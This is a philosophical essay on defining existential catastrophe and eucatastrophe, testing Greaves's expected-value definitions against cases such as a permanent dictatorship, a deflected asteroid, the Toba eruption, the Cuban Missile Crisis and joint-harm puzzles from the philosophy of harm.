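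Robustness leads naturally to objective chances. A permanent dictatorship follows about 100 of a thousand hypothetical crossings that differ by a fraction of a second, and about 100 of a thousand cases where the helper walks on. When a regime with the technology for permanent rule takes over, a permanent dictatorship follows nearly every time. Weighting these frequencies by the value at stake amounts to comparing expected values. Predictability depends on what someone knows, so it leads instead to evidential probability. In Secret lock-in, the loss is robust from the day of the takeover, but only the insiders can predict it.

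Helping the stranger cross isn't a catastrophe on any of the expected-value definitions. Nobody's credence in a dictatorship changes when the stranger reaches the other side. Imaging on the act leaves the probability of a dictatorship at 10%, and so does conditioning, because helping a stranger isn't evidence that a dictatorship is coming. The macro-level chance also stays at 10%. If physics is deterministic, the microphysical chance is 1 both before and after the crossing. To find a loss of 95 units, an evaluator would have to know all of history and compare it with the history in which the helper walked on.

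### One takeover, two descriptions

These verdicts depend on describing the act as "helping a stranger across the road." If the evaluator images on "helping a stranger across the road and thereby causing a permanent dictatorship," expected value falls to 5 units, and the same act is an existential catastrophe. Greaves doesn't raise this problem. It also affects more realistic cases.

Suppose a faction might take over next year. If it does, there is a 10% chance that its rule will become permanent, making the future worth 0. If it soon falls, or never takes over, the future will be worth 100. Imaging on "a takeover" reduces expected value to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90 units, a loss of about 10%. Imaging on "a permanent takeover" reduces it to 0. Yet if the faction takes over and rules forever, both descriptions fit the same event. "A change of government" fits it too, and imaging on that description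 reduces expected value even less, because most changes of government are harmless.

One could reply that these are different events. Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, argues that people may divide the world into events however suits their purposes. A bookmaker would accept a bet on the single event that the Vancouver Canucks reach the finals and the United Kingdom wins the Eurovision Song Contest. Greaves's formulas also apply to propositions, so they already allow a separate loss for each description. But then too many events count as catastrophes, including "a sneeze in Lisbon, followed by human extinction" and the kind act under its longer description.

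Greaves finds it natural to use a thicker notion of "event," on which not every proposition describes an event. That would presumably exclude the sneeze, but it doesn't settle whether "a permanent takeover" is allowed. One possible rule is to describe an event only by features it has when it happens. The description could then mention that those taking over have the technology for permanent rule, but not that their rule lasts forever, since that depends on later history.

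This rule gives sensible results if we know where the 10% comes from. If the faction may secretly have the technology already, as in the earlier example, a full description of the takeover determines whether it destroys everything or does little harm. If permanence instead depends on whether the regime's engineers make a breakthrough five years later, the takeover causes a loss of 10 units and the breakthrough causes a loss of the other 90. But applying the rule requires separating ignorance from chance, and the same requirement makes objective chances hard to use.

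Definition 4.4 avoids the problem by comparing the chances at two times without describing any event, so it doesn't identify which event brought the loss about. If a takeover, a volcanic eruption and a lottery draw all happen between the two times, the formula doesn't distinguish the takeover from the other two. Unrelated good luck in the same interval could even cancel the loss.

The choice of description matters less for deciding what to prevent than for estimating the risk of an existential catastrophe. Suppose a takeover has a probability of 2% and a permanent takeover has a probability of 0.2%. Preventing every takeover adds 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 units of expected value, and preventing only the permanent ones adds 0.002 × 100 = 0.2 units. But the risk of an existential catastrophe is zero if the event is "a takeover" and 0.2% if it is "a permanent takeover." Anyone who publishes such an estimate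 has to specify which event it is about.

### A dictatorship on Monday and an asteroid on Tuesday

A second disaster due soon after the first causes a different problem. Suppose a faction sets up a permanent dictatorship on Monday and immediately uses a secret weapon to destroy an asteroid that would have killed everyone on Tuesday. Nobody else could have stopped the asteroid. The future is worth 5 units under the dictatorship, 0 if humanity goes extinct, and 100 if neither disaster happens. The takeover had a 1% probability, which didn't depend on the asteroid.

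If nobody had detected the asteroid, the expected value before the takeover was 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 5, or about 99 units. If everyone knew about both the asteroid and the weapon, people expected to die unless the faction seized power, so the expected value was 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 units.

| Basis for the verdict | Value before the takeover, or without it | Value with the takeover | Verdict on the takeover |
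|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence, asteroid unknown | 99 | 5 | Catastrophe |
| Evidence, asteroid known | 0.05 | 5 | Eucatastrophe |
| Objective chance, asteroid's path included | 0.05 | 5 | Eucatastrophe |
| Objective chance, impacts treated as random | 99 | 5 | Catastrophe |
| Actual outcome | 0 | 5 | No loss |

People who knew about the asteroid would have been right to hope for the takeover, so it can be called an existential eucatastrophe, even though it may seem absurd to say that of a permanent dictatorship. On their evidence, the future was lost before Monday, once it became clear that nobody else could stop the asteroid.

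The ex post verdict is harder to accept, because it implies that neither event is responsible for humanity having 5 units instead of 100. The takeover brought about no loss because humanity would have died on Tuesday without it, and neither did the asteroid, since the dictatorship would have arisen anyway.

Suppose an engineered virus kills everyone on Monday, and the asteroid strikes an empty planet on Tuesday. Even if everyone knew the asteroid was coming, the virus counts as an existential catastrophe, but only because it destroys 100% of a future that was one day long. The asteroid would have destroyed everything after that day, but it removes nothing because nobody is left.

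### Repairs from the debate about harm

Philosophers who study harm to individuals face the same problem. On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, discusses a 2012 objection from Ben Bradley in which Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, so the account implies that it didn't harm him.

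Hanna replies that the heart attack harmed Batman in one respect, though not overall. Life-saving surgery also does harm because it is invasive, even though it leaves the patient better off. We could likewise say that the dictatorship does harm through its torture and censorship, even though the asteroid would have been worse. But most of the loss is the good future humanity will never have, and the asteroid would have prevented that future anyway. Hanna addresses a similar problem in Batman's case by also counting an event as harmful in one respect if it belongs to a group of events that do harm together.

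The idea of joint harm comes from Derek Parfit, and Neil Feit developed it in 2015. *A new principle of plural harm* (Jedenheim Edling 2021) takes a case from Parfit in which two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. He would be alive if neither had fired, so Parfit and Feit conclude that the two harmed him together. Only the smallest group of which this is true counts as harming him, which excludes Fred Astaire, who is dancing nearby.

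This gives a natural verdict about Monday and Tuesday. Removing the takeover or the asteroid alone doesn't improve the future, but removing both raises its value from 5 units to 100. Together they reduce its value by 95 units, although the takeover by itself did some good. Jedenheim Edling describes a similar case, in which two people each press a button and cause someone horrible pain. If only one had pressed, the pain would have been much worse, and if neither had, there would have been no pain.

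However, the group can include events that did nothing to cause the loss. *Plural harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, 2023) describes a case in which one person shoots a man dead and another then shoots the corpse. The second would have killed him if the first hadn't, so both shots belong to the harmful group. By the same reasoning, the asteroid that hits the planet after everyone is dead is part of the catastrophe.

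The smallest-group rule also goes wrong when two events do harm only in combination. Carlson and colleagues imagine two injections that are harmless separately but deadly when mixed. The victim would have survived if either injection had been left out, so each counts as harming him by itself, and the pair is not the smallest group. Similarly, if two laboratory leaks combined into a deadly virus, each leak would count as an existential catastrophe, but the pair would not.

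Feit's broader principle lets harmful groups combine into larger ones, which fixes this case. But Carlson and colleagues find a contradiction in it. A man with a terrible headache takes two painkillers when one would have been enough, and the extra pill gives him heartburn. Each pill left him worse off, given that he took the other, so on Feit's principle the two pills together harmed him. But if he had taken neither pill, he would still have the headache, so together they also benefited him overall.

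Jedenheim Edling raises a different objection to Feit's principle. A man unknowingly drinks poison and goes to a soda machine because of the bitter taste. An assassin shoots him there before the poison can work. Without the poison he would have stayed away from the machine and lived, so the poisoning alone is the smallest harmful group, and the shooting belongs to no such group. Similarly, suppose a virus that would kill everyone within a month causes a panic that leads to a nuclear war, and the war kills everyone first. On Feit's principle, the war isn't part of the catastrophe.

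Under Jedenheim Edling's revised principle, an event belongs to the group if the victim would have been no better off had it happened without the others. The man would still have died if the assassin had shot him without the poisoning, so the shooting belongs to the group. Carlson and colleagues reply that this includes too many events. Suppose someone shoots a man, his corpse lies frozen at −30°C, and somebody else later warms it to −29°C. The warming requires a corpse, so if it had happened without the shooting, the man would have died in some other way. The warming therefore belongs to a harmful group.

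Petersson rejects joint harm. Suppose two reviewers independently reject his paper, and either rejection would have been enough. If they hadn't both rejected it, one of them still would have, so even the pair of rejections made no difference. He prefers to keep the simple account and accept that the rejections didn't harm him, individually or as a pair. Someone can still be to blame for an act that does no harm, and he suggests explaining this by the effects the act tends to have.

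This agrees with a sensible rule for spending money, since preventing one of two disasters is pointless if the other will do the same damage. But as a definition, it implies that two viruses could wipe out humanity at once without any existential catastrophe. Greaves's definition 4.3 avoids this result if people didn't expect the viruses. If each virus had an independent 1% chance of escaping, expected value was about 98 units beforehand, and imaging on either escape reduces it to 0.

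Another option is to specify what the event is compared with. *Morality by Degrees*, by Alastair Norcross, denies that there are basic moral facts of the form "this act harms this person." As *Some acts really harm* (2025) explains, Norcross thinks the basic facts are about whether an act leaves someone worse off than a particular alternative would have. *Harm and causation* (Northcott 2015) also defines harm by a contrast, and Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, gives priority to the alternatives relevant to the question at hand.

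The takeover would then be a catastrophe compared with a world that had neither disaster, and a rescue compared with the asteroid's impact. Both statements are true, but *Some acts really harm* objects that morality and the law need a definite answer about whether a particular act harmed a particular person. Estimates of existential risk also need a definite answer, because they depend on which events count as existential catastrophes.

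Hanna proposes a fixed comparison for free human acts, in response to another of Norcross's cases. Bobby Knight, in a rage, chokes a philosopher named Phil. He would have dismembered Phil if anger management hadn't helped him stop at choking. On the simple account, the choking did Phil good. Hanna instead asks how Phil would have fared if Knight hadn't tried to hurt him at all, because choking and dismemberment would both have served that basic intention. Likewise, a faction that seized power to dominate humanity, and would otherwise have killed everyone for the same reason, would get no credit for its restraint. The proposal assumes that free agents could have acted otherwise, and it doesn't help with events that involve no intentions, such as asteroid impacts.

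Carlson and colleagues think it is a mistake to define harm by what would otherwise have happened. They understand harming someone as negatively affecting that person's well-being, an idea that also guides *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, by Johansson and Risberg. The dictatorship clearly affects humanity for the worse, whatever the asteroid would have done. But an event is an existential catastrophe only if it removes a large fraction of the future's value, and nobody can measure that fraction without comparing the future with some alternative.

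The debate remains open. In *Bad things*, Feit (2023) still defends and extends the counterfactual account, whereas *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025) discusses the view, associated with Bradley, that the concept of harm is unsuited to the uses philosophers make of it. Arepo responds similarly to the difficulty of defining existential catastrophe by proposing to compare expected values directly. In the case of the dictatorship and the asteroid, preventing only the takeover leaves 0 units, preventing only the asteroid leaves 5, and preventing both leaves 100. Anyone who knows these figures can decide what to do without settling which event brings about the loss.

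## Events that lower expected value but do no harm

An event can count as an existential catastrophe under the expected-value definition without making the future any worse. Suppose that in 2030 a mining company's explosives knock a harmless asteroid onto a path with a 95% chance of hitting the Earth in 2035 and killing everyone. Jets of gas from the asteroid's surface keep nudging it at random, so the 95% reflects real randomness and not just astronomers' ignorance. Nobody can deflect the asteroid, but in 2035 it happens to miss.

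If humanity's future is worth 100 units and extinction is worth 0, the explosion cut expected value from 100 to 5. Unlike an announcement about a comet already on its way, the explosion changed the chance of extinction, so it counts as an existential catastrophe whether we use objective chances or evidence with imaging. Yet once the asteroid has passed, humanity has lost only five years' peace of mind.

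### Catastrophe, then eucatastrophe

Cotton-Barratt and Ord would describe the explosion as an existential catastrophe and the miss as an existential eucatastrophe that cancels it out. An existential eucatastrophe is an event after which there is much more expected value than before. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's main historical example is the origin of life, and they add multicellular life and intelligence, to the extent that these weren't inevitable. More generally, they count passing any "great filter," a step that was unlikely to succeed and on which everything later depended.

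Greaves applies the two labels to a dictatorship that people unexpectedly overthrow. They let us say both that preventing the takeover was worth almost any sacrifice, given the evidence at the time, and that its effects turned out to be far less bad than expected. The changes in expected value also add up correctly. The explosion removes 95 units and the miss restores them, so the net change is zero. If the asteroid had hit, it would have removed the remaining 5 units, for a total loss of 100.

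But the dictatorship at least made people suffer for a while, whereas the asteroid harmed no one. Putting the asteroid's miss in the same class as the origin of life is also odd, because the origin of life created prospects that had never existed before. And expected value can recover from an existential catastrophe without a eucatastrophe. Greaves requires a eucatastrophe to add about as much expected value as there already was, or more. If the danger recedes in ten stages, each of which raises expected value by 35%, it climbs from 5 units back to 100 without any single event that clearly qualifies. Humanity is then as well off as before, despite having had an existential catastrophe and no eucatastrophe.

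Other definitions of catastrophe avoid the problem because they apply to outcomes. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* reviews several of them and treats a catastrophic risk as any probability above zero of a catastrophic outcome. One of them, Richard Posner's, requires a harm "so great and sudden as to seem discontinuous" with what came before. Under both his definition and the ex post definition, the explosion created an enormous risk but no catastrophe followed. Under definition (iii), however, creating a large enough risk is itself a catastrophe.

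### How close Toba came

The Toba eruption, mentioned in the LessWrong thread on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report, may have been a prehistoric near miss. Suppose the probability of extinction at the time was P, and the eruption destroyed that fraction of expected value. With the threshold α set at 50%, it was then an existential catastrophe only if P was above 50%.

The evidence now suggests that P was much lower. The near-extinction theory dates from the 1990s, when researchers argued that sulfur from the eruption had caused a worldwide "volcanic winter." Park, Lane and colleagues tested this idea with mud from Lake Chala, near Kilimanjaro, in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption* (2026). The mud settles in yearly layers that record how wet and how cool each year was, and a 0.3-millimeter band of Toba's ash marks the eruption. The layers just above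 it show a drought of less than two years and cooling of probably no more than about 0.5°C. Park and colleagues conclude that the eruption is unlikely to have affected people in Africa significantly.

Findings from elsewhere mostly agree. According to UT News' *Surviving a Volcanic Supereruption May Have Facilitated Human Dispersal Out of Africa*, people at a site in Ethiopia coped with a longer dry season by eating more fish. *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago* (Clarkson, Harris and colleagues, 2020) reports that people lived there before and after the eruption.

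The evidence from Arabia is less clear. *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* (Bretzke, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a shelter in the Emirates where people left stone tools about 125,000 and 59,000 years ago, but none in between. Toba could have contributed to that gap, although people seem to have used the shelter mainly when water was plentiful. *Genomic evidence supports the “long chronology” for the peopling of Sahul* dates the main migrations out of Africa to after the eruption. If that is right, even severe effects in Asia would have threatened few of our ancestors.

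Much of the uncertainty about Toba has been about how much sulfur it released. Estimates range from 100 million to 9 billion tonnes, but ice cores suggest only about 200 million. Someone who knew only that Toba was the largest eruption in 2.6 million years might reasonably have given P a high value, but not if they also knew about the sulfur. So whether Toba was a near miss depends partly on how fully the eruption is described.

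The commenter who defended the Toba example added that, on some many-worlds theories, the eruption did destroy value, because humanity survived "in less measure." On these theories, every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. If quantum events drive the asteroid's gas jets, the asteroid kills everyone in 95% of the branches that follow the explosion, and the survivors are in the other 5%. The explosion would then be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense.

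### The Cuban Missile Crisis

The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 probably reduced expected value too little to count as an existential catastrophe. According to Bostrom, President Kennedy reportedly once put the probability of nuclear war with the Soviet Union at "somewhere between one out of three and even," a figure that Greaves links to the crisis. Suppose there was a 10% chance that such a war would have ended civilization for good, and that humanity would otherwise have recovered fully in the long run. Even at Kennedy's upper figure, the crisis then reduced expected value by only 0.5 × 10% = 5%. This loss is too small to meet either threshold for an existential catastrophe, although the crisis was a grave existential risk.

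This verdict holds for any estimate of how deadly the war would have been. Even if war had been certain to kill everyone, the loss would have been exactly 50%, and Greaves's test requires a loss *greater* than α.

Expected value was 95 units when the crisis was at its worst, and would have fallen to 90, another loss of about 5%, if war had then broken out. So the outbreak of an all-out nuclear war wouldn't have been an existential catastrophe either, unless it was described as a war from which humanity would never recover. Bostrom still lists nuclear war as an existential risk, because an event counts as one if we can't be sure humanity would survive it.

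He also mentions the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly said it was "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it. Given those credences, the future already had almost no expected value, so the crisis could barely lower it. The more pessimistic someone was in 1961, the less likely they were to count the 1962 crisis as a catastrophe.

### Whether exposure to risk is a harm

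One could defend calling the explosion a catastrophe by arguing that the danger itself harmed people. Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, discusses a smaller case. Beth drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. She has plausibly wronged him, and several writers Rowe names, including Finkelstein (2003) in *Is Risk a Harm?*, think that such a risk can also be a harm. Rowe himself thinks that a risk, whether subjective or objective, can't interfere with Adam's interests in the way a harm must, although imposing it may still be wrong.

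In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou describes Rowe's view as dominant but defends the minority view that people can be harmed by risks they don't want. The majority view also tends to prevail in law. Adar and Perry (2023) note in *Negligence Without Harm* that courts and scholars often treat harm as a general requirement of tort law, the law under which people sue for injuries.

Even if Finkelstein is right that exposure to danger harms people, this gives little support to definition (iii). That harm would remain after the danger had passed. Beth's missing Adam doesn't compensate him for the risk, but in the expected-value calculation a miss restores all 95 units. It would also be surprising if exposure to a 95% chance of extinction were 95% as bad as extinction. The explosion was an outrage, and whoever ordered it deserves punishment, but neither claim requires that the explosion made the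 future worse.

### Near misses in risk estimates

Counting near misses can make estimates of existential risk misleadingly high. Suppose humanity faces a 20% chance of doom, so expected value is 80 units. If the probability of doom rises to 60%, expected value falls by half, to 40 units. By the q/c bound, the chance that this ever happens can be as high as 0.2/0.6, or one in three.

Of 300 planets facing this risk, 60 are doomed. But expected value can halve on as many as 100 planets, including 40 near misses that survive.

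The table shows the greatest possible chance that expected value ever falls by each threshold fraction from its present level.

| Chance of doom | Chance of a 50% fall, at most | Chance of a 90% fall, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 18% | 11% |
| 20% | 33% | 22% |
| 50% | 67% | 53% |

For small risks, near misses can almost double the estimate at α = 50% but can add only about a ninth at α = 90%. They add much less if doom usually arrives without warning. Near misses remain even if we use objective chances, because today's chance of doom should also equal the average of the chances it may have tomorrow.

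The planets' inhabitants could truthfully say that they face a one in three chance of an existential catastrophe, but most people would take this to mean that a third of such planets end in ruin. Multiplying that chance by the full 100 units would give an expected loss of 33 units, when the correct figure is 20.

This matters to forecasters because someone eventually has to judge whether a forecast was right. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Jhrosenberg, who was working on forecasting questions about AI, explained that the team had wanted a definition of existential catastrophe close to Ord's but struggled to find satisfying criteria for deciding whether humanity's long-term potential had been destroyed. Definition (iii) would not make this easier. Under it, the judges would have to announce in 2030 that an existential catastrophe had occurred, even though they would still be alive in 2036.

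### Requiring the loss to be permanent

An obvious way to exclude near misses is to require the loss to be permanent. Greaves includes this requirement in her preferred definition, but for a different reason. She imagines a powerful sadist who creates more people this century than the expected number who will live after 2200, and keeps them all in constant torment. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal.

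If the future was worth 100 units and the torment is worth −95, the sadist has destroyed 95% of the future's value. This case passes the test, but Greaves thinks it may be better to exclude it. The disasters that worry people in the real world lower expected welfare across the whole of humanity's possible future, rather than causing a huge but brief burst of suffering, and a narrower definition keeps attention on those disasters.

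Whether the requirement excludes the sadist depends on what "permanent" means. In one of Greaves's senses the loss is permanent, because it will still be true in the year 3000 that the sadist destroyed 95% of the value that the future had in the 2020s. In the other sense, we count, for every later date, only the value of what happens from that date onwards. The loss is then temporary, because the future from 2200 onwards is as good as it would have been without the sadist.

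The drawback of excluding the case is that the sadist, by stipulation, does almost as much damage as extinction, and anyone who could stop the sadist should try almost as hard as they would to prevent extinction. Such events could go in a category of their own, and *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* compares several categories of this kind. But people who want to know what to prevent would then need to consult more than one category.

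The requirement's effect on near misses is less clear, because we could judge permanence in hindsight or in advance. The explosion's damage lasted only until 2035, so in hindsight the explosion wasn't an existential catastrophe. But the damage looked permanent in 2030, when the expected value of everything from 2040 onwards was down by 95%, as was the expected value of everything from 3000 onwards. Greaves writes of depressed *expected* welfare, which suggests that she means permanence judged in advance. If so, her requirement excludes the sadist but not the asteroid.

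If we judge permanence in hindsight, we face the same difficulty as in Example B, because whether the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe depends on whether anyone later escapes. Expected value collapses and then recovers both when people escape the takeover by luck and when the asteroid misses, so we count both events if we judge in advance and neither if we judge in hindsight. To count only the takeover, we would have to consider how much people suffered in the meantime, which in both cases is a tiny part of what was at stake.

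Judging in advance also has a problem with dictatorships that slowly weaken. Suppose humanity will last another 200 centuries, each worth one unit if people are free and nothing under a dictatorship, and that a new regime has a 0.5% chance of falling in each century. On the day of the takeover, the expected loss is about 63% of the future's value. But because the regime will probably fall eventually, the expected loss over the period from about the 83rd century onwards is below 50%. If the loss has to exceed 50% from every date onwards, the takeover isn't an existential catastrophe.

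A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum welcomed the requirement in Greaves's definition because it could exclude even human extinction if another intelligent species later evolved. Greaves uses "humanity" to mean any intelligent, sentient life that originates on Earth. The commenter estimated that a repeat of the mass extinction 66 million years ago would have only about a 0.05% chance of being an existential catastrophe, assuming that a new intelligent species would take 132 million years on average to evolve and would have a billion years to do so.

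That average is very uncertain, because as far as we know intelligence like ours has evolved only once on Earth. If its evolution was a great filter, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord think it may have been, a billion years might not be nearly enough for it to evolve again. Someone who counts the rise of intelligence as an existential eucatastrophe therefore has reason to doubt that human extinction would be a temporary loss.

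### Hopes that fail

The asteroid threatened a future that people expected, but expected value can also collapse when humanity loses a future that almost nobody expected. Suppose humanity has a 99.9% chance of a future worth 10 units, perhaps some thousands of comfortable years on Earth, and a 0.1% chance of spreading across the galaxies, which would be worth 1,000,000. Expected value is 0.001 × 1,000,000 + 0.999 × 10, or about 1,010 units. If an accident removes the chance of spreading, expected value falls to 10, a loss of 99%, even though humanity would have had the future worth 10 units anyway in 999 cases out of 1,000.

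A commenter in the 2015 thread objected to Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition because an event with a small probability but a very high value can dominate expected value, and the commenter wasn't sure that losing the chance of such an event should count as a catastrophe. Someone replied that Bostrom has exactly this situation in mind. We have a small chance of colonizing the galaxy and beyond, they argued, and this chance carries much of our expected value, so an event that removed it would be a catastrophe. They added that getting stuck on a path with no further progress should normally count as a catastrophe too, even if billions of people go on living good lives.

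This is a fair account of Bostrom's concerns. His 2002 classification includes "crunches," in which human life continues but can never develop into something much greater. His definition doesn't specify how likely that development must have been, but the verdict under definition (iii) depends heavily on it. Losing a 0.01% chance of spreading destroys 91% of expected value, losing a 0.001% chance destroys just under 50%, and losing a 0.0001% chance destroys about 9%. Nobody can estimate the chance of settling other galaxies precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

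Readers who still don't consider the accident a catastrophe can replace expected value with another measure of how good the prospects are, as Greaves allows. For example, someone who ignores all probabilities below 1% would value the future at 10 units both before and after the accident. They would also reject the expected-value rule for choices, and wouldn't sacrifice much to preserve the 0.1% chance. Anyone who would give up a great deal to preserve it already agrees that losing it is terrible.

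Counting such events as existential catastrophes makes estimates of existential risk even harder to interpret than near misses do. Suppose a single expedition will settle whether humanity can reach other galaxies. It has a 99.9% chance of failing, and failure would cut expected value by 99%. If objective chances fix expected value, humanity is almost certain to suffer an existential catastrophe, even though everyone expects the failure and has planned for it.

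### When the likely outcome is still a large loss

Greaves makes a claim that seems to exclude this result. She considers a proposition S, such as that humanity settles space. The future is much better if S is true than if S is false, but either is much better than extinction. Suppose the future is worth 100 units if S is true, 10 if S is false, and 0 if humanity goes extinct. If S has a probability of 50%, expected value is 55. Settling space would raise it by 82%, and failing to do so would lower it by the same amount. In such cases, S coming true is a eucatastrophe and S turning out false is a catastrophe, so making S more likely both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope.

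Greaves is partly replying to Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who distinguish people averting specific threats from people making the world "robustly well-prepared" for whatever comes. They say that the second group is trying to increase existential hope. Greaves finds the connection between preparedness and existential hope obscure, since preparing for future dangers is just another way to reduce risk.

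She then says that if S is already almost certain to fail, S would still be a eucatastrophe, but its failure would not be a catastrophe. This is correct for the values above. If S has a 1% probability, expected value is 10.9 units, and failure reduces it to 10, a loss of only 8%.

But this depends on the values as well as the probability. Let G be the value of the future if S is true, B its value if S is false, and p the probability of S. Expected value is B + p(G − B), and the failure of S removes the second term. The fraction lost is

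p(G − B) / [B + p(G − B)]

This exceeds 50% whenever p(G − B) is greater than B, however small p is. In the case of the expedition, p(G − B) is about 1,000 and B is 10, so an outcome with a probability of 99.9% is an existential catastrophe. Greaves's claim holds only if the good future isn't too much better than the likely one. If the chance of success is one in a million, as in the earlier example of the friendly aliens, the good future would have to be about a million times better than the likely one for failure to count as a catastrophe at α = 50%.

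She similarly claims that S is not a eucatastrophe if it is already almost certain. This holds as long as the alternative is no worse than extinction. But suppose the likely future is worth 10 units and there is a 0.1% chance of a future filled with suffering, worth −5,000. Expected value is 9.99 − 5 = 4.99 units. If the danger passes, expected value rises to 10, about double, so the continuation of ordinary life is an existential eucatastrophe.

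### Events and non-events

One could still exclude many failed hopes on the grounds that nothing happens when they fail. Cotton-Barratt and Ord note that Bostrom compares our situation with the best we could reach, so failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is a catastrophe under his definition. Like Greaves, they prefer to count only events. But Greaves adds that an event that made settling space much less likely could be an existential catastrophe.

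A commenter in the Cotton-Barratt and Ord thread offered a case that can test the distinction. We receive a radio message from an alien craft that passed by a few thousand years ago, looking for intelligent life. The aliens may turn back if we reply within ten years, after which they will be out of range. They might destroy the Earth, or they might raise us to their level of civilization, which the commenter would call a eucatastrophe.

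Leaving the danger aside, suppose there is a 0.1% chance that somebody replies in time and the aliens make our future worth 1,000,000 units, and that otherwise it is worth 10. If a fire destroys the only transmitter on the first day, the fire is an existential catastrophe. If ten years pass and nobody replies, expected value falls just as far, but no event caused the fall.

Greaves's definition in terms of objective chances can't use this distinction, because it compares expected value at two times and doesn't mention events. Suppose the chance of a reply shrinks evenly over the ten years. The first year of silence lowers expected value by 10%, from about 1,010 units to 910, while the last lowers it by 91%, from about 110 to 10. On that definition, an existential catastrophe occurs in the tenth year, even though nobody did anything that year.

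Definitions that refer to events can avoid this conclusion, but they then treat equal losses differently. Under such a definition, someone who followed Maxipok would have reason to protect the transmitter from fire but no reason to remind anyone to use it.
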